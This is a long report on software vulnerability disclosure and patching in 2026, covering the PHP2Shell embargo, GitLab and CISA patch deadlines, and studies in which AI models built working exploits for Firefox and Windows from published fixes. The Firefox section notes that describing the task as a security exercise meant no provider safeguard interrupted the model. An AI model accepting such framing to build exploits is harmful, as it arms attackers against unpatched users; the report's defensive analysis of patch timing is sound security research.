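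There's no public evidence that anyone used those six hours to build an attack, and the early release may do more harm to future embargoes. A distributor that keeps quiet while a competitor ships early leaves its own customers at a disadvantage, so it has more reason to ship early next time. Maintainers may then warn fewer companies, which would leave more users waiting for a package. A maintainer could avoid some of this by agreeing with distributors beforehand on what counts as evidence of an attack, who can end the embargo, and how everyone would then release together.

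### How long can a secret last?

PHP2Shell stayed under embargo for 71 days. OpenAI found the flaw on the day Calif reported it, Wiz reported it 13 days later and Chainguard found it in October. RAND's older figure of 5.7% rediscovery per year would imply only about a 1% chance of anyone else finding a given flaw within 71 days.

The rate at which defenders found the flaw gives a rough estimate of the chance that at least one attacker would find it during a 71-day embargo. Without OpenAI's report on the first day, the discoveries by Wiz and Chainguard come to roughly one per month. If attackers, taken together, are a tenth as likely as these defenders to find the flaw in any given month, the chance is 1 − e^(−71/300), or about 21%. If they are as likely as the defenders to find it, the chance is about 91%. For a 14-day embargo, the same assumptions give about 5% and 37%.

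These percentages are probably too high for PHP2Shell. Calif and OpenAI were both studying PHP that summer, and Chainguard had a tip, so the discoveries weren't independent. An attacker searching all the world's software would have taken longer to reach this part of PHP. The calculation also shows how much a hint matters. Announcing that a critical PHP flaw exists, even without technical details, tells everyone with a capable model which software to search.

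Some embargoes are shorter. Calif reported a flaw in nginx, another widely used web server, on 10 March 2026, and the fix came out on 24 March. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), an outsider noticed the fix in the public code that same day. A two-week embargo leaves less time for leaks and rediscovery, but PHP couldn't have copied that schedule. Its fix changed code that nearly every request uses, and Chainguard says it was still helping to test the fixes on 17 October, so at least some of the ten weeks went into making a fix that worked. If an embargo expires before there is a fix, attackers get the details while most defenders have nothing to install.

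Publishing the report immediately on 11 August would have warned website owners, who could then have changed settings, filtered requests or disconnected their most sensitive servers. But they would have had to keep this up until a fix was ready, while attackers worked from the same report. Attackers would probably have moved quickly, as they did in July after the patch for a WordPress flaw that, like this one, let attackers run commands without logging in. Searchlight Cyber had found that flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which took about ten hours and $25. Working demonstrations were public within hours of the patch, and attacks began less than two days after it.

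PHP did choose to be open about a related flaw that became public two days after the October patches. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation said an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and left the fix to a routine release. In the meantime, owners could switch off the feature that contained the flaw. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) still described the fix as expected on 19 November, nearly four weeks after the flaw became public. Publishing before a fix is ready is easier to defend when there is a simple workaround and few servers are at risk. PHP2Shell's many routes of attack made a workaround less reliable.

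For a flaw like PHP2Shell, the best compromise is probably to tell only the people writing and testing the fix until it is nearly ready, and then give distributors a few days to package it. The maintainers should have an emergency plan from the first day, because someone else may find the flaw at any time. On 20 October they could move the release by only one day because the packages weren't ready.

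### Servers that may never get the fix

VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them reported an end-of-life version, and 85,000 were running the latest versions available before the emergency patches.

None of these numbers is a count of vulnerable websites. One address can host thousands of sites, and a site can use a service that hides its real address. Many servers don't reveal their PHP version, so the number of outdated ones could be well above 758,000. But a distributor may have fixed an old version without changing the version number that outsiders see, and some servers have settings that make an attack harder or impossible.

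Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. Talos was predicting what owners and suppliers will do, so VirusTotal's count, in which the outdated versions make up about 15% of the addresses, can't confirm or refute the estimate. Leaving half the systems unpatched would be a bad result, but in line with Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws already used in attacks.

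The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but the four new releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later. The security team also published minimal source code patches for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which it no longer supported. A distributor or a skilled administrator can build a repaired version from these patches, but they aren't installed automatically, so a small company's forgotten server may stay vulnerable. Owners of servers running older versions have to upgrade or rely on a distributor that sells long-term support. Upgrading can be expensive, because a website written for PHP 5 may not run on PHP 8 until someone rewrites parts of it.

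Supplying fixes for unsupported versions was a good decision, even though it rewards people who don't upgrade, because an attacker who takes over an old server can use it to attack others. If nobody can repair a machine, the options are to filter its traffic, cut it off from the internet or replace it. Otherwise it will stay vulnerable for years while exploits improve. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 23 October the security firm VulnCheck had already found a way around address space layout randomization, a protection that hides where a program keeps things in memory.

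### Breaches without a mass attack

Attackers tried PHP2Shell on a large scale. By 28 October, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses on its decoy servers (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Some attackers who targeted other servers wanted to add them to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that can flood a website with traffic.

Few attempts seem to have worked. On 23 October dozens of experts told Greig that they knew of no success and that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Dusch checked several exploits whose screenshots were spreading on social media and found that they worked only on specially modified copies of PHP. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. But John Hultquist, a threat analyst at Google, said that limited attacks might already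 have begun.

Evidence of attacks appeared within days. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of those used in attacks. Two days later, GreyNoise recorded its first two successful attacks, both from one address and against servers it had left vulnerable on purpose. The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. The attackers turned the firewalls, which each guard a whole network, into hidden entrances. Attacks were not yet widespread in late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

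Disclosure arguably worked. When the details came out, most PHP users could install a patch, the big hosts had been warned, and companies like Cloudflare had filters ready. GreyNoise didn't see a working attack until a week after the release, whereas the WordPress flaw in July was under attack in less than two days.

But PHP2Shell was also, by luck, harder to exploit than the WordPress flaw. The leaked CVE numbers, Calif's video and Chainguard's images all helped attackers before most people could patch, yet the attackers still failed to build a reliable exploit in time. If the flaw had been as easy to use as the one in WordPress, the same mistakes might have led to thousands of compromised sites. The engineering and the packaging worked, but the secrecy failed, and it was luck that this did little harm. GreyNoise also measured the week's delay on its own servers, which a careful spy would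 have no reason to attack, so it may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

PHP also runs inside many products whose buyers have never heard of it, including the firewalls, so a count of websites misses part of the problem. The security company Huntress told organisations to look for copies of PHP in other companies' software, web hosts' control panels and Windows applications. Even if Debian gets an early warning, a firewall isn't fixed until its manufacturer prepares an update and the customer installs it.

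### Was it right to go offline?

The owners of hundreds of websites shut them down around the time of the release. This seems reasonable given what they knew when they had to decide, on the morning of 21 October. They knew that two critical flaws existed, that a video had shown a working exploit, and that they couldn't get a patch until the afternoon. The shutdowns can look like an overreaction in hindsight, because no mass attack followed and the wrong severity score and the fake exploits had made the danger seem worse.

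Going offline makes sense when the expected loss from a break-in is greater than the cost of the outage. Suppose a town's website holds residents' tax records, whose theft would cost €2 million. If there is a 1% chance of a theft before the patch arrives, the expected loss is €20,000. Closing the site for a day probably costs the town less than that, since most residents can wait. At the same odds, a hospital that takes emergency calls through its website would keep it online. So would the owner of a site with nothing worth stealing, though an attacker might still use the server to attack someone else.

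Taking a site offline is much less useful once a patch exists. An owner who can install the patch in ten minutes should do that and reopen. An owner with an outdated version may need to stay offline much longer, or put the site behind a filter while someone upgrades it. Shutting down also doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. Because Amazon saw an attempt on 17 October, owners of sensitive servers had reason to check them for signs of a break-in before reconnecting them.

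Precautionary outages have a drawback that such a calculation omits. If the authorities urge people to disconnect every time a critical flaw appears, and nothing visible happens, people will stop listening. In a month like October, following such advice could have meant being offline often. It would help if the authorities specified which kinds of server were at risk and what had to happen before it was safe to reconnect, so that other servers could stay online.

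### What the Foundation changed

The Foundation's reforms mostly address the two lost years. Several were under way before the leak:

- The security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions and encourages compromises, so that one unresolved objection can't hold up a fix for months.
- A serious flaw whose fix is stuck on hard trade-offs should now reach the Foundation's leadership much sooner.
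- The Ecosystem Security Team now works alongside PHP's own security team.
- Alexandre Daubois joined the Foundation in July to help handle and fix reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to work on hardening.
- The team uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, and has built test environments for every platform that PHP supports.

The new staff have plenty to do. The PHP Foundation reports that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs and also spent time on over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described a problem nobody could reproduce. Majority voting would probably have helped most in 2024, when the team had several possible fixes and could not agree on one. But the minority may be right that a fix will break people's websites. The Foundation could reduce that risk by testing a disputed fix on popular PHP programs before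 the vote, which is easier than dealing with the damage after a release.

Dusch had said that missing even one place where the mistake occurred would be a problem. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of them existed because the fix for PHP2Shell had been incomplete.

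## The Firefox experiment: attacks built from published fixes

PHP's maintainers kept the PHP2Shell fix private for weeks, but most open-source projects leave a patch gap of days or weeks. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do in that time. In their experiment, GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

### Why the fix comes out before the update

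Mozilla keeps three copies of Firefox's code, called main, beta and release. Code moves from one to the next on a set schedule, according to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*. People who like to try new features run test versions built from main and beta. A fix that works on a programmer's machine may crash on an old graphics card or break a bank's website, and often nobody finds out until thousands of different computers have run it. All this code is public, so an attacker can read a fix while people are still testing it.

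Like Apache's projects, Mozilla disguises its security fixes as ordinary improvements. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have the update. But Mozilla can't hide the lines of code it changed.

Firefox fixes used to appear in the public code well before their release. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, found a median gap of 19 days for 18 fixes that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. This delay mattered less when an expert needed several weeks to turn a fix into an attack. In 2020, Mandiant found that 16 of 25 exploits for already patched flaws had taken a month or more to appear.

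### Six versions in six weeks

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, set out to imitate an attacker with little skill and a small budget. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM-5.3 the browser, simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told the model to look for fixes that weren't yet in the released version and left it to work alone. It had 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

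GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. With such a page, an attacker could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 had to do much more than read the fix. In one attempt, it picked out an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to read and change memory inside the browser. It still couldn't get the file, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a full break-in takes one flaw to control that process and another to escape from it. GLM-5.3 diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added more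 stages until the page worked.

It also needed an unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions, and it found the same one in every attempt. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. According to KIberblick, they expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but whether one would work against Firefox 159 was still unknown at the end of October.

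None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, interrupted the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

### How far the result reaches

The $1,000 is the cost of one attack after the preparation was done. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. An attacker who had to repeat all of that work would pay about $17,000 for each of the six versions. But most of the preparation only has to be done once, and a real attacker could skip some of it, because the offline copy was presumably meant to stop the model from looking up what happened after the release date.

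The researchers also spent around $100,000 on Chrome but got no comparable attack. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions might succeed, as might a stronger open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due within days. Still, the Firefox result doesn't necessarily apply to other browsers.

Six successes out of six also leave the method's true success rate uncertain. Even if the versions had been independent trials, a method that works 61% of the time would succeed on all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). They weren't independent, because consecutive versions share nearly all their code and the latest attacks depended on the same unpublished flaw. If that flaw were fixed, the success rate might fall a lot.

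Firefox may have been an unusually good target in those weeks. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that since February, when Mozilla began searching for flaws with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. Firefox 159 alone fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The count is high partly because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself. Each fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found first, so a defender's discovery can help a weaker model attack anyone who hasn't updated.

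But an attacker needs only one success, and the experiment showed that a downloadable model can recognize disguised fixes in a major browser and build an attack before users get the update. A program with fewer developers and slower releases could easily be worse off. KIberblick describes a case from August in which someone scanned a security fix proposed by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared.

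### Windows, where the source code is closed

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, and it ships most security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Outsiders can't see a fix until it ships, but then anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how far Claude models could get using this comparison. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each flaw, the model received the old and new compiled programs, a rough reconstruction of the old source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. It could run its attempts on a test machine as a user with few privileges.

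Claude Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200 in total. For eight flaws, it built a complete exploit that gave the ordinary user full control of the machine. These eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The researchers recompiled every exploit and reran it on a fresh machine, which rules out most ways of cheating. None of the other Claude models completed an exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close.

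An attacker could use these flaws only after getting onto the machine some other way. The test also used a model that only selected defenders had at the time. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on compiled programs, but they expect those models to catch up.

The study also tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox fixes, and it wrote exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. If it had started on the day that fix became public, it would have finished 18 days before the repaired version came out. This was an easier target than Epoch AI's because Xiao and colleagues ran only the part of Firefox that executes web pages' programs. Four months later, an open model was attacking the whole browser.

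Closed source therefore delays attackers until the patch is released. After that, users' safety depends on installing it quickly. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the patch.

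Some organisations use Microsoft's forecast of how likely an attack is to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, and built a complete exploit for one rated unlikely. Microsoft bases its ratings on a human attacker who has to choose which patches are worth several weeks of work, rather than one who can try them all in an afternoon.

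### Counting the days of exposure

A simple sum shows where the time goes. A user is exposed from the moment an attack is ready until the moment they install the fix:

exposure = patch gap + installation delay − time needed to build the attack

For example, a fix might be public for seven days before its release, and a user might install it two days after the release. If an attacker starts as soon as the fix is public and needs 12 to 48 hours to build an attack, the user is exposed for 7 to 8.5 days. The exposure is zero if the user installs the fix before the attack is ready.

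| What changes | Patch gap | Installation delay | Time to build the attack | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 days | 2 days | 12–48 hours | 7–8.5 days |
| The attack takes an expert two weeks | 7 days | 2 days | 14 days | None |
| A better model needs one hour | 7 days | 2 days | 1 hour | Almost 9 days |
| The user installs within 12 hours | 7 days | 12 hours | 12–48 hours | 5.5–7 days |
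| The fix is public for only one day | 1 day | 2 days | 12–48 hours | 1–2.5 days |
| The fix stays private until release | None | 2 days | 12–48 hours | 0–1.5 days |

Most of the increase in exposure came when the time needed to build an attack fell from weeks to days, which took the exposure from nothing to about a week. Even a model that built attacks instantly could add only another half a day to two days, so shortening the other two terms matters much more to a defender than the exact speed of the next model.

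In the starting case, the patch gap is by far the larger of the two, and only the software maker can shorten it. Someone who installs every update the evening it comes out is still exposed for most of the week.

The calculation covers one flaw at a time. If a new exploitable fix becomes public every week and each leaves users exposed for at least seven days, there is never a safe day. Something like this seems to have happened to Firefox, since every version over nearly six weeks was open to attack. Cutting the exposure to 2.5 days per fix would leave 4.5 safe days in each week. An attacker would then have to build a new exploit every week for a short period of use, which is expensive if each costs $1,000 and much of the 2.5 days passes before it works.

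### Releasing more often

If fixes are ready at random times and the maker publishes a new version every 28 days, the average fix waits 14 days for release, not counting testing. The average wait falls to seven days with a release every 14 days, and to three and a half days with a weekly release.

Mozilla has moved down this scale quickly. Until the spring it published a major version every four weeks, with one scheduled update in between. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced weekly scheduled releases, because finished fixes had sometimes waited for weeks and Mozilla was already shipping extra updates at unpredictable times. TechSpot reports that Mozilla also began publishing major versions every two weeks, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September. By 25 November it had reached Firefox 161 (Gonzales, 2026, *Firefox 161 Security Update*).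 Chrome now ships weekly as well.

All six versions that GLM-5.3 broke came out after Mozilla had switched to weekly releases. A weekly release only helps with the fixes it includes, and some fixes were still only in main or beta. Daily releases would save another three days on average, but only if one day were enough for testing. Antipov reports Mozilla's view that a browser needs several days of testing.

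Frequent releases take up staff time, because the maker has to build, test and gradually distribute each one. Meehan kept the quality requirements unchanged and allowed release managers to skip a week. But a small release contains fewer changes, so it is easier to work out which one broke something. Users also have to restart their browser more often, and some will put it off.

In an emergency Mozilla can be much faster. At a hacking contest in 2025, two teams showed exploits that got partway into Firefox, and Mozilla released fixes for both 11 hours after the second demonstration (Attack & Defense, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2*, 2025). Its previous record was 21 hours. But a team can't drop its other work every week to fix a hundred flaws this quickly.

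### Leaving beta sooner

Mozilla can also copy an important fix straight into the release code without waiting for the rest of beta. This shortens the longest part of the total delay, but the fix gets less beta testing. In February, before the schedules changed, *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149* (VanderMeulen, 2026) announced changes to the beta builds to make better use of the time for stabilising a version, which faster cycles shorten.

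How much testing a fix can safely skip depends on what it changes. A fix that adds a missing check in one place is a good candidate for release with less testing, but the PHP2Shell fix was too far-reaching for that.

Letting a model write the fix might also save time, but the fix may be incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing the program's behaviour. An incomplete patch is especially dangerous once it is public, because attackers can use it to work out where to look. These were hard cases and the models have since improved, so the failure rate for an ordinary bug is probably lower. But the researchers advise having an engineer who knows the code check the result, which takes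 up the time the maker hoped to save.

### Keeping the fix private

Based on the table, keeping a fix private until release seems to be the best single remedy, since it removes the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend it. But Mozilla would lose the testers who run main and beta, and would have to test the fix on its own machines or with partners who would keep it secret.

The Linux kernel's developers chose to handle AI-found bugs in public, the opposite of Mozilla's approach, and both choices make sense. Mozilla has paid staff who can review a patch privately, and it controls the update that reaches most of its users. The kernel depends on many outsiders, and other organisations package and distribute its code. For a volunteer project, a private fix that only two overworked people have read may be riskier than a public one.

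Mozilla has gone back to a partial form of secrecy. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a regression test, a small program that triggers the old bug to make sure it doesn't return. The test gives attackers much of what they need to exploit the bug, so Mozilla now withholds it until the patch is out. This has little downside, but Anthropic's results suggest it won't do much against a strong model. Xiao and colleagues removed the regression tests from the Firefox fixes they gave to Mythos Preview, and it still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws.

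As with Windows, privacy also does nothing about the installation delay.

### Separating flaws that work together

A full attack on Firefox needs at least one flaw inside the sandbox and another to escape it, so Mozilla plans to release fixes for the two layers at different times. If it published both fixes together, an attacker could work out the whole attack from them. If it waits until most people have installed the first fix before publishing the second, the fixes reveal only one flaw at a time that still works against most users. The attacker has to find the other unaided, in code that Mozilla has already searched with the best models available.

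The drawback is that the second flaw stays in the browser longer. In the illustrative case, that means another nine days in which somebody might find it independently. Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, says that the plan requires changes to several development processes and that Mozilla doesn't want it to slow down repairs. Antipov's report from the end of October gives no starting date.

Staggering releases wouldn't have stopped GLM-5.3's latest attacks, because the model found the second flaw itself. Staggering would still help, because every attack would then depend on finding an unpublished flaw, and each one that Mozilla fixes makes the next harder to find. The repair in Firefox 159 may therefore have protected users more than any change to the release schedule would have, at least until a model finds another flaw to use instead.

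### Automatic updates and the fear of a bad one

Automatic updates shorten the installation delay, and the user only has to restart. Firefox downloads its fixes in the background, which is one reason Xiao and colleagues regard it as close to the best case for defenders. But an automatic update can also break millions of computers before anyone has a chance to refuse it.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file contained data for recognizing attacks, and a mismatch between that data and the program reading it crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they started, so somebody had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

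The CrowdStrike outage is a reason for vendors to release updates in stages, though many people took it as a reason to install updates later. CrowdStrike had tested the file with a checking program that contained a mistake, and then sent it to all its customers at once. Customers who had chosen to stay one version behind got it too, because that setting covered the program and not the data files. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed before it stopped the release.

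That hour is short compared with the seven or more days in the example above. Every weekly Firefox release includes a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the update first. This catches crashes well because they show up within minutes. It is worse at catching faults that corrupt a few files or affect only one kind of printer, and only a longer test protects against those. Makers can also keep the previous version ready so that a machine that fails to start twice goes back to it automatically, though that version still has the flaw the update was meant to fix.

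For browsers, the risk of delaying a security update now outweighs the risk of releasing a faulty one. A faulty update usually disrupts people's browsing for some hours, and they can use another browser in the meantime, whereas the theft of passwords can't be undone. The answer is less obvious for hospital infusion pumps, or for software that runs deep inside the operating system, where one mistake can stop the whole machine. Their updates should roll out more slowly, even if this leaves them exposed for a few more days, provided that something else protects them until the update is installed.

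Some products can't be updated quickly. KIberblick reports that Ament and colleagues worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, because updates for these often take weeks or months. If a phone maker needs 60 days to pass on a public fix, an attacker who builds an exploit in two days has 58 days left to use it. Xiao and colleagues add industrial controllers and medical devices, which owners can often update only during fixed maintenance periods. More frequent releases by the maker of the original software don't shorten these waits, so having fewer flaws in the first place helps such devices more.

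## The GitLab flaw of August 2026: how organisations can patch in days

After a fix is released, the people who run the software have to install it before attackers work out what flaw it repairs. In August 2026 they had about two days to do this for GitLab, a program that teams of programmers use to store code, review one another's changes and prepare new versions for release.

On Monday 17 August, GitLab (2026) released an emergency fix for CVE-2026-19478, a flaw in its GraphQL interface, which other programs use to request data. With a single request, someone without an account could change or delete public projects on the server, or ban their maintainers.

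SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the security firm watchTowr reproduced the attack within minutes, using only GitLab's announcement and the patch. On Wednesday, watchTowr's decoy servers recorded the first attempts by real attackers. The firm had warned that attackers with AI would soon catch up, though exploiting a flaw this simple may not have required AI.

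Forging an approval could do much more harm than deleting a project. GitLab records who approved each change before it became part of a project. Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo told SecurityWeek that an attacker could forge this record to make it look as if a trusted colleague had approved malicious code, which the company could then ship to customers. Nobody had reported such an attack, but a company that patched late had reason to ask its reviewers whether they had really approved recent changes.

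### Why hosted customers could ignore the warning

Customers of GitLab's hosted service did not need to do anything, because GitLab had already installed the fix on its own servers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19478* (2026) reports that GitLab reserved the CVE number on 10 August, so it knew about the flaw at least a week before the announcement. Companies that ran their own copies of the software found out at the same time as the attackers.

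The upgrade was easy for many owners. GitLab said it required no new database changes and that installations spread over several machines shouldn't need to go offline. Owners of older versions had more work. Paganini (2026), in *GitLab Patches Critical Unauthenticated GraphQL Vulnerability*, warns that versions 18.2 to 18.10 had the flaw but got no patches of their own, so their owners had to upgrade to 18.11.11 or later.

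A fixed patching schedule would have been too slow here. GitLab publishes regular updates on the second and fourth Wednesdays of each month, and it released the emergency fix five days after the 12 August update. An administrator who installed only the regular updates would not have had the fix until 26 August, a week after the attacks began.

### Deciding what to patch first

Few organisations can apply every fix this quickly, so they have to choose which ones to rush. That requires an inventory that lists each machine, its software and version, who looks after it and whether it is reachable from the internet. Field Effect's *Critical GitLab vulnerability exploited days after disclosure* (2026) advised companies to find all their internet-facing GitLab servers, check the versions and see which projects were public. With a good inventory, this takes minutes instead of requiring someone to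 ask every department.

Exposure to the internet determines who can attempt an attack. A GitLab server that only staff can reach has the same flaw as a public one, but an attacker has to get into the company's network before exploiting it.

Severity is usually measured by the CVSS score, from 0 to 10. The GitLab flaw scored 9.4 because an attacker could exploit it fairly easily over the internet, without an account or help from a user, and do serious damage to data. The score is the same for every company, even one whose only GitLab server is switched off. High scores are also too common to help much in deciding what to patch first. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026, of which 7,995 were rated high or critical.

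The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams, updates the estimates daily using a statistical model trained on past attacks. The combined chance for many flaws can be high even when each estimate is low. If a company delays patching 100 flaws that each have a 1% chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that attackers somewhere will try to exploit at least one of them within 30 days is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

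CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws used in confirmed attacks. On 5 December 2026, it had 1,814 entries with deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. That is few enough for an organisation to check them all. But CISA adds a flaw only after an attack, which is too late for the first victims.

### Three days for American agencies

Until June 2026, CISA gave civilian agencies of the US government two weeks to fix a newly listed KEV flaw, whichever machine it was on. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) now bases the deadline on four questions: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gets total or only partial control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, and the agency works out the first for itself.

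Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines, which agencies must meet from 7 December:

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, and check for a break-in | On the KEV and gives total control |
| 3 days | Some flaws not on the KEV, such as one that gives total control of an exposed machine through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other KEV flaws and several other risky combinations |
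| 60 days | Lower risks, such as an automated attack that gives partial control of an unexposed machine |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

When CISA tried the rules at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws on its machines needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. With so few urgent flaws, an agency can treat each one as an emergency.

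*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the KEV, or flaws without a patch. Three days is hard for an agency that has to test the patch on an old system, but attackers exploited the GitLab flaw in less time than that. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but they can use the four questions without adopting the deadlines.

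### How fast attacks and repairs are

Estimates of the time before an attack vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and attack for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of the attacks it tracked started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) similarly found that attackers tried 63% of 332 exploited flaws within a week. But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 flaws on the KEV and found a median of 272 days between publication and listing as exploited. For 47% of the flaws, it took more than a year.

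These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Heaton measured when CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The KEV also began only in 2021, so a flaw from 2017 shows a gap of about four years even if criminals used it immediately. The faster estimates come from studies of recent flaws, so they leave out any that attackers will first use later, such as in 2029.

Old flaws remain useful to attackers. In the first week of September 2026, decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing PHP programs, according to Zero Day Clock. Organisations therefore need to respond quickly to new flaws and keep working through the old ones.

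Defenders take much longer than a week to patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for others. These data are from February, before the number of new flaws rose sharply. Verizon found a median of 43 days, but it studied different organisations and used a different method. Verizon also found that about 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw. For the first time in the nineteen years of Verizon's report, attackers get in this way more often than with stolen passwords (Heaton, 2026, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*).

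### The catalogue falls behind

This ranking depends on the CVE catalogue, which is growing faster than forecast. In February, FIRST predicted about 59,000 new entries for 2026, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). A September forecast put the total at 96,000 (O'Flaherty, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026). The actual total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). If December matches November, the year will end at around 123,000, above the top of FIRST's range.

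The monthly CVE total was 3,009 in November 2025 and nearly six times that a year later. Some of the growth comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, and their practices differ, but such changes are unlikely to explain a jump that large.

The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to these entries. NIST, the standards institute that runs the database, processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind (NIST, 2026). In April it stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws on the KEV, in software that the federal government uses and in software it considers critical, according to Prismor's *TrapDoor* (2026). NIST set aside most of its older backlog, though anyone can e-mail to ask it to analyse a particular entry.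 According to a chart by Poleg, the share of new entries that the database had rated fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026.

Most entries still have a severity score from whoever reported them, but they no longer get a second assessment. A second assessment matters more now that AI tools report so many flaws and tend to overrate their severity.

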